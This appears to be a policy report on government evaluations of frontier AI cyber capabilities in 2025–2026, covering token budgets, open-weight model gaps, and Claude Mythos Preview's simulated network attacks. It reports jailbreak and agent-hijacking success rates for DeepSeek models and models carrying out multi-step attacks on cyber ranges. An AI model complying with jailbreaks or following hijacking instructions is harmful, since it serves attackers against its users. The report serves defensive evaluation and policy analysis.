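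Extra tokens helped a lot in some fields and hardly at all in others. On a set of only 12 expert-level mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. On medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points. On the cyber puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

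Newer models made better use of large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks more consistently, so progress looks faster when the token limit is higher. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% cyber horizon at the frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double every 2.9 months on the steeper trend.

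This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, when a task took a person twice as long, the minimum number of tokens any model needed was 1.6 to 2 times as high. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models would have failed those tasks anyway, so the limit has little effect on their results, but it hides much of what newer models can do.

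The right budget depends on the purpose. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, while results at low budgets are more informative about misuse by people with little money. The gap between the two can close quickly because the price of tokens keeps falling. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. In July 2026, METR (2026) similarly argued that a plain score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise a measure has to account for spending.

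### What officials can rely on

The most robust finding is that the length of tasks AI can do on its own has been growing very quickly, with doubling times of months. If a test overstated every horizon tenfold, the doubling time would stay the same. At METR's original rate, the error would shift the date when AI reaches any given horizon by less than two years. METR also found similar trends on tidy and messy tasks, although models did worse on the messy ones.

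METR and AISI reached this finding with different tasks and different human experts. Their results are not fully independent, since AISI uses METR's method and METR has run its tests on AISI's software, Inspect, since January. Many of the models also come from the same few companies. But shared methods alone are unlikely to have produced such fast growth in both software and hacking ability.

The exact rate is much less certain. The estimated doubling time for the same models' horizons can be three months or five, depending on the starting date, the tasks and the token limit. The horizons of the best models are even more uncertain, because both teams have run short of tasks that those models fail. Neither team has measured how a longer horizon translates into successful attacks on a defended network.

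This makes the time horizon better suited to planning than to lawmaking. A law that applied to every model with an eight-hour horizon would have to specify the tasks, the success rate, the token budget and what to do about cheating, and a developer could argue over each. A ministry deciding how soon to repair its computer systems can work with a range. In May 2026, AISI urged organisations to strengthen their basic security straight away, although it said the evidence could not be used to predict when AI would reach any particular level.

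## 2025 to 2026: measuring the gap to Chinese and open-weight models

The time an organisation has to strengthen its security depends partly on when attackers can get a capable model of their own. Restricting access to a closed model helps only until a company publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Governments therefore also track how long the capabilities of leading closed models take to appear in models that anyone can download.

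In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI describes this delay as preparation time for defenders. If open models trail by six months, limiting a dangerous closed model to trusted customers gives those customers roughly six months to find and fix their own weaknesses. AISI also sees benefits in open models. Users can run them without sending data to a developer, and some safety research requires access to a model's parameters.

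Most of the models in these comparisons are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' parameters and charge far less than foreign competitors. But the gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States, because OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

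### CAISI's first assessments

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published its first results on 30 September. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model outperformed the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

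The differences in security were larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI's announcement did not give a gap in months.

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable from China when it came out, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. Officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether China had caught up, depending on which benchmark they looked at.

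### How to compare models that took different tests

CAISI combines such results using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together, based on which questions each model answered correctly. A plain average gives easy and hard questions the same weight, and it can't fairly compare models given different tests.

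If C is a model's capability and D is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − C)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Every extra 400 points of capability multiplies its odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty succeeds about 91% of the time.

Suppose model A took only an easy test and solved half of it, while model B took only a hard test and also solved half. A third model took both, solving 91% of the easy test and 9% of the hard one. If the questions within each test are equally difficult, the third model must be 400 points above A and 400 points below B. B is therefore 800 points above A, even though they had no questions in common. CAISI's software makes this kind of comparison for 35 models at once by finding the model capabilities and question difficulties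 that best fit all the results.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians designed the standard methods.

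### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI first expressed the gap in months on 1 May 2026, when it estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model scored 800 points, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance of succeeding.

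DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. The two estimates differed mostly because they used different benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, leaving an American model little room to do better. It did much worse on two tests whose questions CAISI had reason to think were not in its training data. On abstract reasoning puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

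CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. It did not state a gap in months, but the release dates imply gaps of about six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

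The apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in the tests. The earlier estimate gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly, and the later estimate left that field out. On most of the benchmarks run on both models, GLM-5.2 scored only one or two percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on PortBench it scored two points lower. Its clearest gain was in hacking puzzles, where it scored 39% compared with an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

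### The British estimate

In July 2026, AISI published its own estimate of the gap in hacking ability alone. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, then ran them ten times on "The Last Ones", a cyber range with about 20 machines. A full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's. The two overall gaps and CAISI's hacking gap are the times between each model's release and the release of a comparable American model.

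| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closest American model | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
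| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The difference between CAISI's and AISI's headline figures overstates their disagreement. The two institutes used different hacking tasks, but both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the same American model. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek covers subjects that AISI did not test. AISI also found a longer gap on its cyber ranges than on separate tasks. Open models may have caught up faster in individual skills than in carrying out a long plan, but AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

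AISI's headline estimate of the gap fits the best open model better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the range than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the frontier. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim that the gap narrowed, because the 2025 figures come from internal tests. Low token limits can hide the abilities of newer models, but AISI ruled out this source of error by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and finding that each open model still matched the same closed models.

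A low price makes a weaker model more useful to an attacker. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, though repeated attempts would not help with a step the model can never complete.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day K3 had displaced Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, at the top of a popular coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and released their findings on 23 July, while the parameters were still unpublished.

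The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

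On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The first model to complete it, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only that spring. A defender concerned with whether an attack can succeed at all might therefore put the gap at about three months. The gap would be larger for reliable attacks, since the best closed models finished six or seven runs out of ten.

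UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the gap in months. They had run only a few tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The range also has no active defenders and was built with a route to the target. Their result supports only the limited warning that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the parameters anyway, under a custom licence. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice, but neither government had the power to delay the release.

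### What a gap in months can hide

Random error is a fairly small part of the uncertainty in the estimated gap. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 28 points either way. American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. Changing the benchmarks, by contrast, can shift the estimated gap by several months.

The pace of the leader matters too. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every d months, a follower that is L months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

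2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of eight months, an eight-month gap puts open models behind by a factor of two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a gap of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's latest range, puts them behind by a factor of 2.25. On these figures, the gap shrank in months but grew slightly in capability. The comparison is rough because the two doubling times cover different periods, but it shows that "catching up" can refer to either time or capability.

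Percentage gaps can also mislead, because when the best models near the top of a benchmark, the difference between their scores shrinks whether or not the weaker one is learning to do what the stronger one can. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

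Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 fell from third in Artificial Analysis's general ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models.

Most importantly, a past gap does not show when open models will match the current leader. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. With a delay of four to seven months, an equivalent open model would have been released between August and November. Late in the year, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still predicted a Chinese equal to Mythos "within months" and put the general gap at six and a half months.

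### CAISI's interest in the answer

The American reports are politically useful. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". CAISI is also instructed to assess the state of international competition, and it tested how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which covered the eight-month estimate, suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda and pointed to an independent index that showed a steady gap.

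CAISI's main defence is its method. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had failed. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and it reproduced some of their published scores to check that the setup worked. DeepSeek also had an interest in the outcome, and it chose which of its own results to publish.

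CAISI has also reported findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. AISI, which does not report to Lutnick, reached the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

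A fixed set of tests can still favour one side, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench because it is private. CAISI's measurements look sound enough to show that Chinese models trail in hacking and software. The criticism applies more to how Lutnick presented the measurements and to the choice of questions for CAISI to ask.

### Chips, copying and the case against slowing down

American officials and campaigners have drawn opposite lessons from the gap. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted. After Kimi K3 came out, he cited the model as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

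Others use the same number to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese labs could not keep up without American chips. On this view, the gap is small partly because chips still reach China despite the controls, and tighter controls would widen it.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, to extract capabilities from American models. Unlike restricting chips, restricting access to American models might stop this. That summer, the US government also applied export controls to some of Anthropic's models.

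ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to copy, so the true gap might not shrink. Cutting American companies' computing power would reduce the lead more. These estimates concern situations nobody has observed, but they undermine Sacks's assumption that Chinese labs gain a month for every month American labs delay.

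The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Kimi K3 assessment took two institutes seven days and covered only hacking. To meet a three-day deadline, evaluators would probably have to rely on automated tests.

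There is little sign that any particular estimate has decided policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes a visit to Washington. Several people told her that the US needed a larger lead before it could slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large. She concludes that "numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions". Without an agreed target, officials can justify the same export controls whether the gap is four months or nine.

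### How China tests models and controls their export

China has its own evaluators, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it regularly. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Its 2026 plans include measuring how much coding AI does on its own, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. That resembles the Western interest in AI that speeds up AI research, though a model can write a lot of routine code without doing any research.

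Beijing has mostly encouraged open models. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was consulting companies about export controls that month.

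On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14. Technologies facing a ban include tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this interim step and predicts it will give officials better data for deciding what to license.

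The draft combines several signals that Western governments have tried. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* says a model is covered if it used 10^26 operations of training compute, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten on a qualifying measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, in which a model must also have been trained on "important data". Akin, a law firm, still considered the scope unsettled on 20 November. A top-ten rule would be awkward to apply, because a model can drop out of the ranking when a foreign rival releases a better one.

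The commerce ministry gave safety as its reason. A spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could use the technologies against critical systems, and that oversight would keep AI under human control (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The Indian Express' commentary finds this only partly convincing because the list also covers chip design and large computing clusters, which it says carry no misuse risk. It reads the draft as a way to gain the kind of leverage Washington has over chips. The ministry did not cite a test by CAICT or any other evaluator in its public explanation.

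The draft's treatment of open models matters most to defenders in other countries. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source exports, so it would not by itself lengthen the delay that AISI measures. Officials could lengthen that delay later by making the licences harder to get. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, but the Chinese developer would keep control of it.

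## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the first rapid response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to selected defenders instead. This was a practical test of the idea that holding back a closed model gives defenders time to prepare.

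Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It planned to offer models of this strength more widely only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

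Anthropic said that over a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

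Developers had already fixed those two. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that would let it prove later that it had known the details. This kept the details from attackers, but outsiders had to take much of the claim on trust.

### AISI's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model before its release and published results within a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. UC Today, a trade publication, noted that the model was not dramatically better than its rivals on isolated tasks. Its lead was clearer on AISI's two cyber ranges.

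Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It finished in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three complete runs. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. No earlier model had completed a run, but Mythos Preview still got stuck in seven of its ten runs.

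The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and did not complete the range, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easier than a real target because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone gave it access and told it to attack, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

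The model was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Drew Breunig had inferred from this that, to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. This inference leaves out the work of repairs, since a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to attack.

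AISI's analysis only partly supported Anthropic's claims, though Willison thought it backed them up. AISI tested the model on simulated networks and did not check the thousands of flaws in real software. But it ran models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on the same range, while Anthropic's announcement had compared the model only with its own Opus 4.6. AISI also told officials plainly what the result did not prove.

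### GPT-5.5 and a stronger Mythos

Anthropic estimated in April that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but one did so in about three weeks. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in two of ten runs, and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of isolated puzzles, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

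OpenAI had chosen different release terms for GPT-5.5. Anyone could use a version with strict safeguards, and vetted defenders could apply for one with fewer. The safety of the public version therefore depended on how well its safeguards worked.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which had gone through further training. The table shows how many runs each model completed.

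| Model | AISI's results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5's result rose from two completed runs to three. It may have tested a different version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", apparently the less restricted version for defenders, but AISI's own post calls it GPT-5.5. Three is AISI's more recent figure. The change is too small to matter, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would complete two or fewer runs out of ten about 38% of the time by chance.

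The improvement in Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish six or more runs out of ten only about 5% of the time, and the newer version also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what frontier AI can do. A government that tests a model only once, before release, could therefore be relying on an outdated result a month later.

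### Warnings to British businesses

On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders about the threat. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis 2026), they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They also cited its estimate of how quickly capabilities were doubling, but rounded it down from 4.7 months to four. OpenAI had expanded its own programme for cyber defenders the night before, and the ministers took this as a sign that the advance was not confined to one company, which GPT-5.5's results confirmed two weeks later.

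They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse their response to a serious attack and get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that covers basics such as software updates and passwords. They also recommended a free service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that warns organisations of possible attacks. The advice was not new, and the letter created no legal duties.

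Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar appeal in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). His agency had been working on the problem before the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Mythos results. The two bodies had already released a joint post on using AI to harden systems and detect threats, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces. The NCSC later told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of software fixes they would have to install quickly.

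On 21 April, Natalie Black, infrastructure director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), she also cited AISI's test, but described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting flaws, whereas AISI had called it "a step up". She told the operators to assess the risk from frontier AI, follow the NCSC's advice and expect Ofcom to check on their progress. Her request carried more weight than the ministers' letter because these operators already had legal security duties.

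The next day, Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build automated defences for critical networks in a speech at CYBERUK, a government security conference, according to the UK government. On 23 April, New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which advises the country's senior leaders and network defenders.

### Banks and their supervisors

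Financial officials in the United States had moved faster. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two men arranged the meeting at short notice, although many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event.

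Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had mentioned discussions with US officials but made wider release conditional on its own safeguards, not government approval. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in late April the White House urged the company not to give more organisations access. By then the government had begun to influence who could use the model, though it had no formal power to decide.

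The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. The Bank of England planned a similar meeting, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the NCSC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would also attend. On 14 April the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)).

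Finance ministers and central bankers were gathering that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but many wanted to talk only about AI, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from around the world. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

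On 22 April the Bank of England's industry group met and declared the financial sector "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury then issued a much less reassuring joint statement, which the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) dates to 15 May. The three bodies said frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become steadily more exposed.

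The statement, which the FCA published, tells firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers' software and consider automated defences. It adds no new requirements. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* that at the end of May the Bank and the FCA still said they did not want to regulate AI in finance, because the technology was moving so quickly.

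Banks in the euro area could not use Mythos at all, while large American banks with early access were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had found in their systems. Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told euro-area banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026)). The European Commission was seeking its own access.

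European supervisors took longer to act but asked for more. In June the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). On 7 July the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, told the largest banks to submit action plans by 31 October that set out resources, named responsibilities and deadlines (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She postponed an annual questionnaire on computer risks by five months to free up staff for the work.

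Euronext's *ECB tells banks bolster AI cyber defences, peers take lighter approach* observed that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone than the ECB that day. The ECB could be firmer without a new law because EU rules already required banks to manage these risks.

### CAISI's agreements and change of director

While these warnings were going out, the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI, the American institute, after four days. The Commerce Department had chosen Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted when they realised where he had worked.

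The department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that the department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still in the hiring process. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview. The administration had turned away someone with inside knowledge of Anthropic when it needed to understand the company's most capable model.

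On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

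MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. CAISI could now test models from five leading American developers, but the agreements were voluntary.

In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) called this a course correction by an administration that had spent a year dismantling its predecessor's safety policies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, feared that innovation would slow to "the speed of Washington". Janet Vestal Kelly, who leads a conservative advocacy group, welcomed the tests as protection for children and jobs. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept reviews that took a few days or weeks.

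The new arrangements were not very stable. Transformer reports that later in May, without giving a reason, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three agreements. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

### Which evidence officials acted on

Anthropic's announcement prompted the earliest responses. Bessent and Powell met the bankers before AISI had published anything, the Bank of Canada held its meeting three days later, and the press had reported the Bank of England's plans by 10 April. Bailey's remark on 14 April also referred to Anthropic's findings. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* traces the urgent talks among British and American regulators to the company's claims.

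AISI may have had some influence in private, since British ministers could have seen its results before publication. But there is no public sign that American officials relied on those results when they called the meeting, and Anthropic had been talking to them directly.

The open letter of 15 April is the strongest evidence of AISI's influence. Kendall and Jarvis wrote it after the test, cited the result and used AISI's growth estimate to argue that companies should prepare for stronger models. They might well have written to businesses anyway, given the alarm in Washington and in the press. Without AISI, though, they would have had to rely on the developer's own description of Mythos and would have had less reason to present it as part of a trend. In Ofcom's letter, Black cited both AISI and the ministers, so AISI's effect on it was partly indirect.

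The case is weaker for the joint statement that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued on 15 May. They did not name AISI in it, although AISI took part in a meeting of the Bank's industry group that month. Their claim that models already exceeded a skilled practitioner was also broader than anything AISI had concluded from its two undefended ranges.

CAISI's agreements may have had causes other than Mythos. Nine months earlier, the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models with developers, and NIST's announcement did not mention Mythos. Carvao thinks concern about hacking drove the change in policy. Mythos most likely sped up work that the government already had reason to do. Concern about hacking also helped lead to the executive order on covered frontier models in June.

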